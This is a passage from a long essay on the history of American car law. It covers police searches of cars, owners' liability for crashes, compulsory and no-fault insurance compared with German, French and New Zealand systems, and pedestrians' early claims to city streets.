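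The manual's eleventh edition, published in December 2023, gives the method less weight. It tells engineers to consider a road's surroundings, its crash record and the people walking and cycling there, and advises against relying on the 85th percentile alone on urban main roads. Practice may change more slowly. Shill reports that many officials thought the method was compulsory even under the old manual, a belief the Federal Highway Administration called a "myth", and that state rules can restrict how far below the measured speed officials may set a limit.

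### What traffic law did to policing

In *Policing the Open Road* (2019), the legal historian Sarah Seo argues that enforcing these rules changed American policing. Before the car, respectable citizens had little to do with the police, who spent much of their time on drunks, vagrants and other people at the margins. But nearly everyone who drove broke traffic laws. Cities hired more officers to enforce them, and courts had to decide what an officer could do after stopping a car.

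The main early case, *Carroll v. United States*, arose during Prohibition. In December 1921, federal agents on the road between Grand Rapids and Detroit recognised George Carroll, who had agreed to sell them whisky a few months earlier but never delivered it. They stopped his car without a warrant, tore open the seat and found 68 bottles of spirits. The Supreme Court upheld the search in 1925, ruling that officers could search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that it held illegal goods. The Court reasoned that a car could be gone before a judge issued a warrant.

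In Seo's account, decisions like this gave the police wide discretion over ordinary drivers, which they often used unfairly, especially against Black Americans. The Court widened that discretion in 1996, when it ruled in *Whren v. United States* that an officer may stop a car for any traffic offence, even if the officer's real reason for stopping it is something else. Since most drivers break the speed limit at some point, an officer who follows a car for long enough can usually find a legal reason to stop it.

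The power to search also expanded beyond its original justification. In 1970 the Court approved a search at a police station, after officers had arrested the occupants and taken the car away. In 1985, in *California v. Carney*, it relied on a second reason, that people can expect less privacy in a vehicle because the state regulates vehicles so heavily, for example through licensing.

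## Why did courts treat the car as an ordinary object?

American courts made a special rule for searching cars, but in injury cases they mostly held that a car was a vehicle like any other, subject to the same fault rule as a wagon. Even if a victim could prove fault, the driver might be a chauffeur or a teenager who could not pay. Many early lawsuits were therefore about whether the victim could collect from the car's owner, who in those years was usually rich.

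### Lewis v. Amorous

On 25 September 1905, nine-year-old Branch Lewis Jr. was on his way to join friends skating on a road in Atlanta when a car ran into the crowd of children without warning and killed him. The driver, Percy Pybus, was 19 and was breaking a city ordinance by driving without a licence. He had borrowed the car from Clinton Amorous, whose father Martin owned it. *Dangerous Instrumentality* (Jain, 2004), an anthropologist's study of how American courts thought about cars, reconstructs the case partly from the original court papers.

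The boy's mother, Rosa Lewis, sued Martin Amorous and the two owners of the garage where he kept the car, asking for $20,000. Prosecutors had already charged Pybus with murder, and nobody disputed that he had been negligent. The court had to decide whether Amorous and the garage owners were also liable.

Her lawyers first relied on the law of agency, under which an employer is liable for injuries an employee causes while doing the employer's work. They argued that Pybus was acting for the owner because he had driven with Clinton's permission. The Georgia Court of Appeals saw no sign that he was doing the owner's work. It gave the example of a pedestrian hit by a chauffeur, who might have a claim against the owner if the chauffeur was working, but not if he had taken the car out for his own pleasure. Jain wonders whether employers pressed their chauffeurs to say they had not been working.

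The lawyers also argued that a car was a dangerous instrumentality, a legal class that included dynamite, guns and ferocious animals. The owner of such a thing could be strictly liable for the harm it did, even if a borrower or a thief was using it. Lewis's petition described the car as large, heavy, very fast and difficult to manage, and pointed out that its owner meant it to run on public streets.

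In November 1907 the court rejected this too. Judge Powell wrote that people should fear the drivers, because cars were usually harmless until somebody drove them. He added that few Georgia judges earned enough to own a car, but some had ridden in one and learned that it could be nearly impossible to get it moving. Cars, he wrote, did not belong with "bad dogs, vicious bulls, evil disposed mules and the like".

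This is a weak answer to the petition, because dynamite is also usually harmless until somebody sets it off. The comparison with animals has some merit, since a vicious dog can bite while its owner is asleep, but Lewis was complaining about a car that someone was driving.

Her petition also made the more modest argument that letting an inexperienced youth drive such a machine was itself careless. That argument later succeeded in other courts, according to *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation*, a survey Richard Nixon published in 1936 as a law student at Duke University. By then an owner could be liable for knowingly lending a car to someone too young or inexperienced to drive it safely.

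### Horses, steamboats and railways

Judges usually compared the car with horses, carriages and bicycles. Jain argues that steamships and railways would have been better models, because they too were powerful machines that depended on a system around them. Congress had regulated steamships for safety since 1837. Some courts had already gone further in 1824, holding steamboats to full liability because the boats added so much danger. The judges thought this would help the industry, since people would travel more if they trusted the boats. Jain suggests that if courts had followed that example with cars, the cost of crashes might have fallen on very different people.

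The railway is a less promising example, because a judge who thought of the car as a small train would probably have arrived at negligence anyway. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, a legal history of how machines changed accident law, argues that railways and factories moved American courts from strict liability to negligence in the mid-nineteenth century. Railway victims could at least sue a large company that was legally responsible for what its employees did. Most car owners had far less money, and only 27 percent of the cars registered in 1929 carried liability insurance.

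Judges knew that cars were dangerous. In 1905 California's Supreme Court called them "highly dangerous when used on country roads" and upheld a county ordinance that banned them from the highways between dusk and dawn. But the special rules for dangerous things applied mainly to unusual ones. Jain quotes a standard legal handbook that says a steam engine throwing sparks on a highway calls for strict liability, while a fire in a fireplace or an authorised railway engine does not. The handbook acknowledges that cars kill thousands of people, but says they are exempt from strict liability because they are now a customary sight on the street. On this reasoning, the case for strict liability became weaker as more people bought cars, regardless of how many people the cars killed.

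### Huddy's book

Xenophon Huddy, a New York lawyer, did a lot to spread the view that cars were ordinary. In 1905 he could still discuss every reported case on drivers' liability in a four-page article. He published his book in 1906, and courts were citing it by the next year.

In the preface to the second edition of *The Law of Automobiles*, Huddy (1909) wrote that two important principles had become settled since the first edition: a car was not dangerous in itself, and an owner who lent one was not liable for what the borrower did. Huddy reprinted Powell's joke in full and objected only to the suggestion that cars were unreliable. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that the car was "not to be classed with railroads", whose dangerous character justified special obligations.

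Huddy was not neutral. He thanked the *Horseless Age*, a motoring magazine, for its help, and said that men prominent in motoring had encouraged him to write the book. Jain argues that judges relied on the book so heavily that Huddy in effect made the law he claimed only to collect.

This probably gives him too much credit. He reported that every high court to consider whether cars were dangerous in themselves had given the same answer, and most of those judges would have known the law of horses and carriages without his help. He also seemed slightly uneasy about how far courts had gone in protecting owners, writing that the ruling that an employer was not liable for a chauffeur driving for himself, even with permission, had "gone almost to the limit". But lawyers had so few cases to go on that his convenient book, in which he called the question closed, must have discouraged some of them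 from reopening it.

### Finding an owner who could pay

Nixon wrote that courts had given up their most effective tool for making owners pay when they refused to call the car a dangerous instrumentality. The courts spent much of the next thirty years looking for other tools.

Courts at first kept to the old limits on an owner's liability. The Georgia Court of Appeals (1911) applied *Lewis* to an employee who had driven a car to dinner instead of leaving it at the garage as instructed. Later, judges elsewhere found new ways to hold owners liable. Most states came to presume that a car's owner was responsible for the driver unless the owner proved otherwise. If the owner was in the car, courts readily inferred that the driver was his servant. Maine's highest court said it would not let an owner "shuffle" himself into the position of a mere passenger and leave a penniless driver to face the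 claim.

The courts' boldest invention was the family purpose doctrine. Under ordinary agency law, a father was liable if his son crashed while driving to buy the family's food, but not if the son was driving for pleasure. Courts in some states removed this distinction by declaring that a father who bought a family car had made it his business to provide recreation. A son driving for pleasure was therefore acting as his father's agent, and the father was liable for the crash.

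New York's highest court found this absurd. It said nobody had ever argued that a man who let his family use his boat or golf clubs had gone into the business of entertaining them. The Tennessee court that decided *King v. Smythe* in 1918 more or less admitted the point, but said that practical justice mattered more than "some esoteric theory concerning the law of principal and agent". Other courts interpreted "family" as broadly as "purpose", and one counted a priest's housekeeper as a member of his family.

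Legislatures in California, Iowa, Michigan, New York and Rhode Island acted more directly, making owners liable whenever someone drove their car with their consent. Nixon added Massachusetts, where compulsory insurance had much the same effect. Of the six states, only Iowa already had the family purpose doctrine, and Nixon inferred that legislatures felt more need to act where judges had refused to. Six states is a small sample, but if he was right, the judges' partial fix may have helped the old rule survive by making it less harsh.

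Courts read the new statutes narrowly, and an owner could escape liability if the borrower kept the car past an agreed hour. By 1936 these narrow readings mattered less, because most owners with money carried insurance, and most policies covered anyone who drove with the owner's permission.

### Victims who were also careless

Under the rule of contributory negligence, a victim whose own carelessness contributed to an accident could recover nothing, even if they had found someone able to pay. The rule was hard on children because, as Jain notes, a court could treat playing in the street as negligence in itself.

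Courts had worked out some exceptions before the car arrived. A careless victim could still recover if the driver had a "last clear chance" to avoid the accident and failed to take it. Many courts applied this exception even when the driver had not noticed the danger but should have. A careless victim could also recover if the driver had been reckless rather than careless.

The larger change was in who decided what counted as careless. Judges had developed fixed rules for common accidents, which let them dismiss a claim without leaving it to a jury. In a 1927 railway-crossing case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who could not otherwise tell whether a train was dangerously near should get out of the car and look. Seven years later the Court declined to apply that standard, and Justice Benjamin Cardozo warned against turning standards of behaviour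 into rules of law without enough experience.

As fixed rules like this one lost force, more cases reached juries, where victims generally did well. A survey of courts in four cities found that plaintiffs won about two thirds of verdicts. A Baltimore judge reported that jurors who thought both sides were at fault might ignore the instruction to award nothing and reduce the damages instead. By 1936, four states had made this approach law, allowing courts to divide the loss according to fault.

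Nixon described all this as a "steady erosion of fault". That fairly describes the results, but the formal rule had barely changed, and most states still told juries to award nothing to a victim who had been careless.

### Passengers and wives

For people riding in the car, the law moved in the opposite direction. In 1917 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that a driver who gave someone a free ride was liable only for gross negligence, a much worse failing than ordinary carelessness. The court reasoned that someone doing a favour should owe less than someone paid for the same job. *How Automobile Accidents Stalled the Development of Interspousal Liability* (Katz, 2008) reports that almost thirty states passed similar "guest statutes" between 1927 and 1939.

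Nixon thought that legislatures were worried mostly about collusion, rather than gratitude, and that insurance lobbies may have encouraged them. A driver with insurance lost little if a friend sued him, and might even help the friend win.

Katz found that the same fear changed the law of marriage. Under the old common law, a wife could not sue her husband because the two counted as one legal person. Between 1914 and 1920, most courts facing the question for the first time let wives sue for personal injuries their husbands had inflicted deliberately. Then the typical case became a car crash in which the husband was insured, the couple were on good terms, and both wanted the wife to win. One judge called such a suit a "raid upon an insurance company". From 1921 to 1940, the great majority of courts refused to let wives sue. They saw no legal reason to distinguish careless harm from deliberate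 harm, so they also turned away women whose husbands had attacked them.

An Oklahoma court that allowed these suits replied persuasively that a man buys insurance to cover anyone he injures by careless driving, and that an insurer unwilling to cover his wife can exclude her in the policy.

### Florida's exception

Florida's Supreme Court accepted the argument that had failed in Georgia. It classed the car as a dangerous instrumentality in *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson*, which came before it in 1917 and again in 1920. An owner who let someone else drive was liable if that person drove carelessly, even if the driver was neither an employee nor a relative. The victim still had to prove that the driver was at fault, so the owner's liability was much narrower than the strict liability that applied to dynamite.

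Nixon believed that Florida had given up this rule in 1931, but its courts kept using it and applied it to a car rental company in 1959. It remains part of Florida law, with limits. In 1999 the state legislature capped what a private owner who lends a car must pay in most cases, and the Graves Amendment, a federal law of 2005, protects rental companies that were not themselves negligent. Cars remained plentiful in Florida under the rule, which suggests that a similar rule would have been workable in Georgia.

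### What buyers gained from MacPherson

Buyers had a different problem, which was holding the manufacturer liable. Under a rule called privity, a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to people it had a contract with. Most drivers bought from a dealer, so they had no contract with the manufacturer. The leading precedent was an 1842 English case in which a coach driver failed to recover damages from the contractor who had supplied the coach.

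Donald MacPherson was injured when a wheel on his Buick collapsed because its wooden spokes were defective. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court let him recover damages from Buick. Judge Cardozo wrote that precedents from the age of the stagecoach "do not fit the conditions of travel today". He held that if a product was likely to endanger life when carelessly made, the manufacturer had to make it carefully for the people who would use it, even if someone else had sold it to them. Other states followed over the next few decades.

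The same reasoning could have helped Rosa Lewis, since the law on borrowed horses did not fit the conditions of travel in Atlanta either. But Cardozo's opinion attributed the danger to faulty construction, not to cars themselves. Jain sees this as confirming that a properly built car was an ordinary product.

The distinction left people outside the car with little protection. A buyer could sue over a wheel that broke, but a pedestrian had little hope of suing over a car that the factory had built as intended. In 1958 a California court rejected the claim of a six-year-old boy who had walked into a parked Ford and lost an eye on its radiator ornament. The court said that Ford did not have to guard against that risk. Bystanders gained some rights against manufacturers from the 1960s, around the time the federal government began regulating vehicle design.

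### Were judges on the side of drivers?

Jain thinks Powell wrote like someone who would have liked a car of his own. He knew about cars from riding in them, and he complained that they would not start. In Jain's view, courts went on to allocate responsibility in ways that consistently favoured drivers and manufacturers. Shill argues more broadly that many American rules, including injury law, shift the cost of driving onto people who don't drive.

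Nixon's evidence makes "consistently" hard to accept. If judges had simply sympathised with car owners, they would hardly have invented the family purpose doctrine, which made wealthy fathers pay for their sons' pleasure drives. Jain is more persuasive about design, where bystanders kept losing for decades. (Jain does not claim that liability would have produced safer cars, only that the courts' way of thinking left most of the cost with the injured.)

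Gifford puts more weight on the technology itself. A new machine changes how often people get hurt, how badly, and how hard it is to prove who was responsible. He argues that these changes, together with the machine's usefulness, determine whether a society settles on strict liability, negligence, or a scheme that pays limited sums without proof of fault. Cars put pressure on the old rules. By 1929 they caused 29 percent of accidental deaths in the United States, compared with 7 percent for railways, and a crash that took a second or two was hard to reconstruct in court.

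But Georgia and Florida had the same cars and adopted different rules about owners, so the technology cannot explain the difference. Gifford's factors also seem able to support opposite outcomes. In his account, more severe injuries helped push courts towards negligence in the railway age, then helped build support for moving away from it in the car age.

*When Cars Crash* (Engstrom, 2018) focuses more on how crashes later changed the law. In the abstract, which appears in Legal History Blog's *Engstrom on Cars and Torts* (2018), Engstrom counts some 3.5 million deaths and argues that these and the injuries caused fundamental changes. The legal scholar John Goldberg, who reviewed the article in Jotwell, agrees with most of it but thinks Engstrom overstates one effect. Engstrom suggests that suits against people who lent cars to bad drivers, or left their keys where a thief could find them,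 helped create a general category of liability for enabling someone else's wrong. Goldberg doubts that this category exists, since courts do not hold banks liable for financing a bad driver's car.

Engstrom's broader claim fits the record well. Within about thirty years of *Lewis*, car crashes had changed the law on owners, passengers and marriage. The claim is also compatible with Jain's account, because courts can start with a rule that suits owners and then spend decades making exceptions to it.

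Courts may have treated the car as an ordinary object because of existing law rather than sympathy for drivers. By 1905 negligence was already the general rule for accidents, and courts classed few things as dangerous. Rosa Lewis was asking for an exception, and most judges were reluctant to make one for a machine that was becoming more common every year. Even in Florida, where the courts did make one, she would still have had to show that Pybus was careless.

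## Why did the United States keep fault when other systems were on offer?

Rosa Lewis had a rich man to sue, but many people hit by cars in the 1920s had a good case against a driver with no savings or insurance, and so could collect nothing. Elsbree and Roberts (1928), in *Compulsory Insurance Against Motor Vehicle Accidents*, estimated that at most a fifth of American car owners carried liability insurance, which pays the people a driver injures. They also cited an estimate that a quarter of victims with a valid claim could not collect, though they suspected that figure was too high. By then cars were killing more than 25,000 Americans a year.

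Nearly every state eventually made drivers buy insurance, but only a minority ever tried dropping the requirement that victims prove fault.

### Compulsory insurance

Massachusetts passed the country's first compulsory insurance law for motorists in 1925, and it took effect in January 1927. To register a car, an owner had to have a policy or bond covering injuries up to $5,000 for one person and $10,000 for one accident, or deposit $5,000 with the state. If an insurer refused a driver, a state board could order it to accept him. The state's highest court approved the bill in advance, relying partly on the dangerous instrumentality doctrine, which most courts had refused to apply to cars in injury cases. But victims still had to prove that the driver was careless.

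Other states chose weaker laws. Connecticut's financial responsibility law took effect in the same month. Such laws generally let people drive uninsured until they had an accident, after which they had to show that they could pay for the next one or risk losing their licence (Robinette 2013, *Two Roads Diverge for Civil Recourse Theory*). They did nothing for the victim of the first accident. New Hampshire's law of 1927 let a court order a driver who was probably at fault to put up security after the crash, but a driver with no money could not provide it.

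Insurers had a lot to do with this preference. In Massachusetts an official appointed by the governor set the premiums, and motorists had many more votes than insurance companies. Shippen Lewis, a Philadelphia lawyer who favoured compulsory insurance, wrote in *The Merits of the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan* that the resulting rates were unfair to many of the companies. He thought insurers' greatest fear was that states would start selling insurance themselves. Financial responsibility laws avoided both problems and required nothing of drivers who had never had a crash.

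In 1936 Massachusetts was still the only state with compulsory insurance. Britain had adopted it in 1930, in the same Act that abolished the 20 mph limit, and let insurers keep setting their own premiums. Deak reports in *Compulsory Liability Insurance Under the British Road Traffic Acts* that motorists complained little about the cost, so compulsory insurance did not require political control of premiums. Britain also kept the fault rule. The House of Lords passed a bill in 1934 to abolish it for road accidents, but the Commons did not pass it.

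### The Columbia Plan

Lewis had directed the most thorough American study of the problem. A committee of lawyers and judges, working for a research council at Columbia University, investigated what happened to crash victims for over two years and published its report in 1932. Its figures show that how victims fared depended heavily on whether the driver had insurance.

| Result of the crash | Victim paid something, insured driver | Victim paid something, uninsured driver | Losses covered, insured driver | Losses covered, uninsured driver |
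|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary disability | 86% | 27% | 69% | 11% |
| Permanent disability | 96% | 21% | 63% | 5% |
| Death | 88% | 17% | 77% | 7% |

The last two columns make the system look better than it was. For deaths, the committee counted only medical and funeral bills as losses, and for permanent disability it left out the victim's future lost wages. Payment could also be slow. Half the claims for death or permanent disability took more than six months to settle, and a third took more than a year.

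The committee proposed to replace fault with a version of workers' compensation, under which employers already paid injured employees without proof of blame. It would have worked as follows:

1. Every car owner would buy insurance.
2. If the car injured a pedestrian or a passenger, the owner's insurer would pay, whoever was at fault.
3. If two cars collided, each owner's insurer would pay for the passengers in that owner's car and for the driver of the other one.
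4. Payments would follow a schedule, with a percentage of lost earnings each week up to a maximum, and fixed sums for people without earnings.
5. A state board would settle disputes without a jury, and victims could not sue for more.

The plan would pay nothing to a driver who hit a lamp-post, and Lewis thought that paying such drivers would invite fraud. The fault rule would still apply to property damage. The committee estimated that premiums would be at most 61 percent higher than those in Massachusetts if benefits matched those under New York's generous workers' compensation law. With the lower Massachusetts benefits, premiums would be slightly lower than before.

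### The case against it

P. Tecumseh Sherman, a lawyer who advised an association of insurance executives, attacked the plan in a 1936 symposium to which Lewis also contributed. Most of his examples in *Grounds for Opposing the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan* involved undeserving victims. A careful owner would have to compensate a drunk driver who ran into him. A robber who dashed into traffic while escaping could draw a pension from the owner of the car that hit him, perhaps while serving his sentence. Insurance would spread the cost, but Sherman thought careful motorists would still pay too much of it.

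Lewis answered that many accidents come from a moment's forgetfulness, and that no driver can be perfectly attentive all the time. He also pointed out that insurers already paid most claims with little regard for fault. In Boston and Worcester, where every driver in the study had insurance, the companies paid something in 92 percent of 1,749 cases.

The two men came closer to agreeing about fraud. An injured worker usually wants to return to full wages, and an employer can see when he does, but Sherman asked what would stop a housewife or a retired man from claiming for months after recovering. Lewis called this a serious problem and suggested regular examinations by the insurer's doctor. He was less worried about high earners, who might get back less than a fifth of their losses. His heart could not "bleed profusely" for them because they could buy their own accident insurance cheaply.

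Sherman also noted that the plan would miss people hit by stolen cars, hit-and-run drivers and uninsured cars from other states. Lewis thought closing most of the gaps in coverage was better than closing none. But the number of uninsured cars from other states would fall only as those states adopted the plan, so the first state to adopt it would gain less than later ones.

Sherman's best objection was cost. He thought that compulsory insurance alone might nearly double premiums in big cities, and that the plan would then multiply them by 1.61, bringing them to more than three times their existing level. Medical costs worried him most. In Massachusetts, the cost of medical benefits under workers' compensation had risen by about 450 percent between 1915 and 1930, and nobody knew how much further it would rise. Lewis replied that the committee had made an honest estimate, which experience would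 correct, and that losses per car had risen no faster in Massachusetts than elsewhere.

State constitutions were another obstacle. Pennsylvania's guaranteed trial by jury and barred the legislature from limiting damages for injuries, except in workers' compensation. Elsbree and Roberts, who favoured replacing the fault rule with a compensation scheme, suggested letting victims choose between compensation and a lawsuit, while making lawsuits as unattractive as possible. They proposed making the fault rule harsher, for example by rejecting the claim of any pedestrian who had crossed away from a crosswalk.

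No American state adopted the Columbia Plan. The Canadian province of Saskatchewan introduced a no-fault scheme in 1946.

### The no-fault wave

By the late 1950s most American drivers had insurance, but many victims still went unpaid. Morris and Paul (1962), in *The Financial Impact of Automobile Accidents*, interviewed people injured around Philadelphia in 1956. About 47 percent received nothing from the other party or its insurer, and lack of insurance explained only a minority of these cases. Another third received more than double their medical bills and lost wages. People with trivial injuries tended to get either nothing or much more than they had lost, probably because a small claim often costs an insurer more to fight than to pay.

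In 1965 two law professors, Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell, revived the idea of paying without proof of fault in *Basic Protection for the Traffic Victim*. They changed the Columbia Plan so that victims would claim from their own insurer and, in return, give up the right to sue over less serious injuries. A careful driver's insurer would therefore not have to compensate the drunk who hit him, so Sherman's most damaging example against the Columbia Plan no longer applied.

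Massachusetts was again the first state to adopt the new system, in 1971, and sixteen states had no-fault laws by 1975. All of them still allowed lawsuits for serious injuries. Some required a minimum amount of medical bills, and others described the injuries that qualified. These thresholds kept many cases out of court. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, found that even modest thresholds halved the number of successful claimants.

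No new state adopted a no-fault law after 1976. Engstrom (2012) writes in *An Alternative Explanation for No-Fault's Demise* that no-fault went from seeming "inevitable" to apparent failure within a decade. Nevada repealed its law in 1980, Georgia in 1991, Connecticut in 1993 and Colorado in 2003.

The other twelve states still have no-fault: Florida, Hawaii, Kansas, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York, North Dakota, Pennsylvania and Utah. The North Dakota Legislature listed the same twelve in 2003, and PropertyCasualty360's *Introduction and Development* (2025) lists them too. Kentucky, New Jersey and Pennsylvania let drivers choose between no-fault and the older system. Florida's legislators regularly try to repeal theirs, but Insurance Business' *Florida revisits no-fault repeal* reports that some insurers and Governor Ron DeSantis have resisted. The latest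 bills died in committee in both houses on 13 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *FL S0522* (2026) and *FL H0769* (2026).

### Was no-fault any better?

Supporters of no-fault insurance had promised lower premiums, but they were wrong. A study by the research organisation RAND, described in Insurance Journal (2010), found that injury costs under no-fault were 12 percent higher than under fault-based insurance in 1987 and 73 percent higher by 2004. Repeal seems to have saved drivers money. *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) found that household spending on car insurance fell by 12 percent after states dropped no-fault.

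RAND's main explanation was medical costs, as Sherman had feared. People with no-fault policies tended to use more specialised treatment. Their car insurers may also have paid for care that health insurers covered in other states, in which case part of the 73 percent was a cost moved from one insurer to another. RAND did not measure how large that part was.

These laws may also not have been a fair trial of no-fault, because states gave victims new benefits while leaving many of them free to sue. In *The effects of a choice automobile insurance plan on insurance costs* (1998), RAND researchers projected that drivers in fault states could save about 60 percent on injury cover under "absolute" no-fault, which allows no claims for pain and suffering. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog objects that most savings of this kind come from paying victims less. It cites an earlier RAND report in which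 the average victim kept $3,645 after legal costs under the fault system and $3,182 under no-fault. Both points can be true, since much of the money an absolute scheme would save is compensation for pain and suffering.

The evidence on road deaths is more mixed. Drivers who are less afraid of lawsuits have less reason to be careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that limiting lawsuits raised deaths by about 6 percent. Of the earlier studies they review, one from 1982 found an increase, another repeated that analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and two others found no significant effect. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, which covers 1982 to 1994, also found higher rates of fatal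 accidents.

Cohen and Dehejia reasonably attribute some of the disagreement to the earlier studies' failure to separate no-fault from compulsory insurance, which most states introduced at the same time. But *No-Fault Drives Again* (Hager 1998) gives a good reason to expect a small effect. Drivers already fear injury, the loss of their licence and harm to their families, and most have insurance to pay any damages. An increase of a few percent is plausible, though the studies do not settle it.

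### Germany, France and New Zealand

Germany moved away from fault much earlier. Its motor vehicle law of 1909 made the keeper of a car, usually the owner, liable for injuries caused by its operation, without proof of carelessness. The keeper could avoid liability by showing that the accident was unavoidable and not caused by a defect in the car. The law capped payments and did not cover passengers, but victims who could prove negligence could sue for more under the ordinary rules.

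The main rule is still in force as section 7 of the Road Traffic Act. A 2002 reform extended it to passengers generally and narrowed the keeper's main defence to force majeure, an extraordinary outside event.

German courts can reduce a payment if the victim was partly to blame, so a drunk driver who causes a crash may get little or nothing from the other car's keeper. Sherman noted that European laws worked this way and that the Columbia Plan did not. An American state could therefore have met one of his main objections by copying Germany. Deak, who had advised the Columbia committee on foreign law, wrote that Americans tended to regard Continental laws with "indifference, if not with distrust".

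Railways probably help explain the difference. Prussia had imposed strict liability on them in 1838, and the German Empire did so in 1871, so German legislators had a model for dangerous moving machines. American courts had mostly settled on negligence for railways, and each country treated cars roughly as it already treated trains.

In 1930 France's highest court held that the keeper of a car was presumed liable for the harm it caused and could not escape liability by proving that he had been careful. A law of 1985 went further for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers. They are now compensated for their injuries unless their own inexcusable fault was the only cause of the accident. Children under 16 and people over 70 are compensated even then, unless they deliberately sought the harm. An injured driver's own fault can still reduce or bar the claim.

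New Zealand made the biggest change. Since April 1974, a public scheme has compensated people for accidental injuries, on the road or anywhere else, and victims have generally been unable to sue for compensation. The scheme pays 80 percent of an injured worker's lost earnings, up to a limit. New Zealand had required motorists to carry liability insurance since 1928, so insurers had built a business around the old rule there too. Cohen and Dehejia cite a 1989 study by McEwin that linked no-fault in New Zealand and Australia to a 16 percent rise in fatal accidents, more than most American estimates.

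### California's $15,000

Compulsory insurance pays victims only up to the policy's limit. In 1967 California set its minimum coverage at $15,000 for one person's injuries and $30,000 for all the injuries in an accident. It did not raise these minimums until January 2025, when it doubled them.

Consumer prices rose about 9.4 times between 1967 and 2024. The $15,000 minimum would have had to rise to about $141,000 to keep its value. By 2024, $15,000 was worth about $1,600 in 1967 money, a loss of 89 percent. The new minimum of $30,000 is worth about a fifth of what the legislature required in 1967. Medical prices rose faster still, so the minimum lost even more of its value against hospital bills.

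Other states also let inflation erode their minimums. The $5,000 that Massachusetts required in 1927 was equivalent to about $70,000 in 2017, but the state's minimum that year was $20,000, according to a table from the Connecticut General Assembly (2017). Louisiana still required only $15,000 in July 2025, as Hawaii DBEDT's *The State of Hawaii Data Book 2024* shows. Michigan's minimum rose from $20,000 to $50,000 between 2017 and July 2025, so legislatures can raise their minimums when they want to.

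Inflation lowers the real value of the minimum coverage every year without a vote, but raising the minimum takes a new law and makes the cheapest policies more expensive. Drivers notice a higher premium, while most of the people who would benefit don't yet know that they will be hit. Higher minimums may also make the roads less safe. *On the Road Again* found that increases in state minimums between 1982 and 2006 were associated with higher death rates, perhaps because better-insured drivers took less care.

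### What held fault in place

In the 1930s, insurers did the most to block compulsory insurance and the Columbia Plan. Later, trial lawyers became the most prominent opponents of no-fault. They had a lot to lose, since car accidents account for most American injury claims and about three quarters of the money paid on them. RAND found that the lawyers successfully appealed to the public's distrust of insurance companies. Many people also disliked the idea that bad drivers would escape the consequences of their driving.

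Routine settlement of claims made the fault rule more tolerable. An insurer with thousands of claims can settle each one according to its chances in court, without establishing who was to blame. If a claim might bring $10,000 in court and the victim has an even chance of winning, about $5,000 is a sensible offer, even though a court would award all or nothing. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross interviewed claims adjusters at three insurers for a book published in 1970, which Robinette summarises. Their supervisors mainly wanted them to close cases quickly, and the easiest way to do that was to pay something. Most claimants who could prove a financial loss got some money, including many who would probably have lost in court.

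As more drivers bought insurance, fewer victims were injured by someone who could not pay. Compulsory insurance spread to 22 states by 1975 and to every state except New Hampshire by 2013. Health insurance and sick pay also covered some of the losses that had alarmed reformers in the 1920s. Seriously injured people were still left short of money, but these changes removed much of the political pressure to replace the fault rule.

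No-fault was also hard to keep separate from the system it replaced. Engstrom (2015), in *Exit, Adversarialism, and the Stubborn Persistence of Tort*, finds that claims kept returning to the courts, and that the no-fault schemes became slower and more combative and involved more lawyers.

The higher cost of no-fault is a good reason for a state to keep fault today. But it cannot explain why every state kept fault between 1932 and 1970, when none had tried no-fault, or why twelve states have kept no-fault since 2003. No state has switched in either direction since 2003, so changing systems seems difficult whichever one a state starts with.

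## How did city streets come to belong to cars?

Under the fault rule, an injured pedestrian's claim depended partly on whether he belonged in the road. In 1910 most people in American cities thought he did. They crossed wherever they liked and shared the street with wagons, streetcars, pushcart sellers and children at play. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* describes a 1914 safety campaign in Rome, New York, that asked residents, with limited success, not to "visit in the street" or manicure their nails on the streetcar tracks.

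By custom, anyone could use the street as long as they did not endanger or obstruct other people. Horses and streetcars had always strained this custom, but drivers could not follow it at the speeds that made cars worth buying. The country had one car for every 30 people in 1916 and one for every 7.4 in 1923, according to New Mobility Agenda (2010).

Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. In cities, about three quarters of the dead were pedestrians. About half of the pedestrians killed were under 18, according to the University of Virginia (2006). Bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to their children, and safety parades included floats that showed cars as demons.

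### Judges, juries and police

Local judges mostly took the pedestrian's side. A Chicago judge said in 1913 that the city's streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". In 1921 another Illinois judge struck down a rule in Joliet that made pedestrians cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A New York traffic judge said in 1923 that driving was a privilege, which the state could limit or withdraw. That same year, a safety expert wrote that the average juryman made the car's owner pay, whoever was responsible for the accident.

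Contributory negligence was much harder on pedestrians, but juries often ignored it. It also did not apply to traffic offences or city ordinances, which most of the judges Norton quotes were dealing with.

Some cities tried to control pedestrians well before the car industry took up the cause. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* describes a bargain the city attempted in 1917. Cars were limited to 8 mph in the business district and 15 mph in residential areas, and in return pedestrians had to keep to pavements and crosswalks. Police arrested a schoolteacher who stepped off a streetcar and crossed in the wrong place. That August they arrested a Mrs Mongan for hitting an officer who grabbed her arm as she cut diagonally across a junction. In Kansas City, women used their parasols against policemen who tried to keep them out of the road,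 and the police relaxed enforcement.

### The Cincinnati vote

Drivers in Cincinnati ignored their half of the bargain too. In June 1922 a committee there announced a petition for an ordinance requiring every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 mph. Nobody would then have to catch speeding drivers. About 42,000 people signed, more than a tenth of the population.

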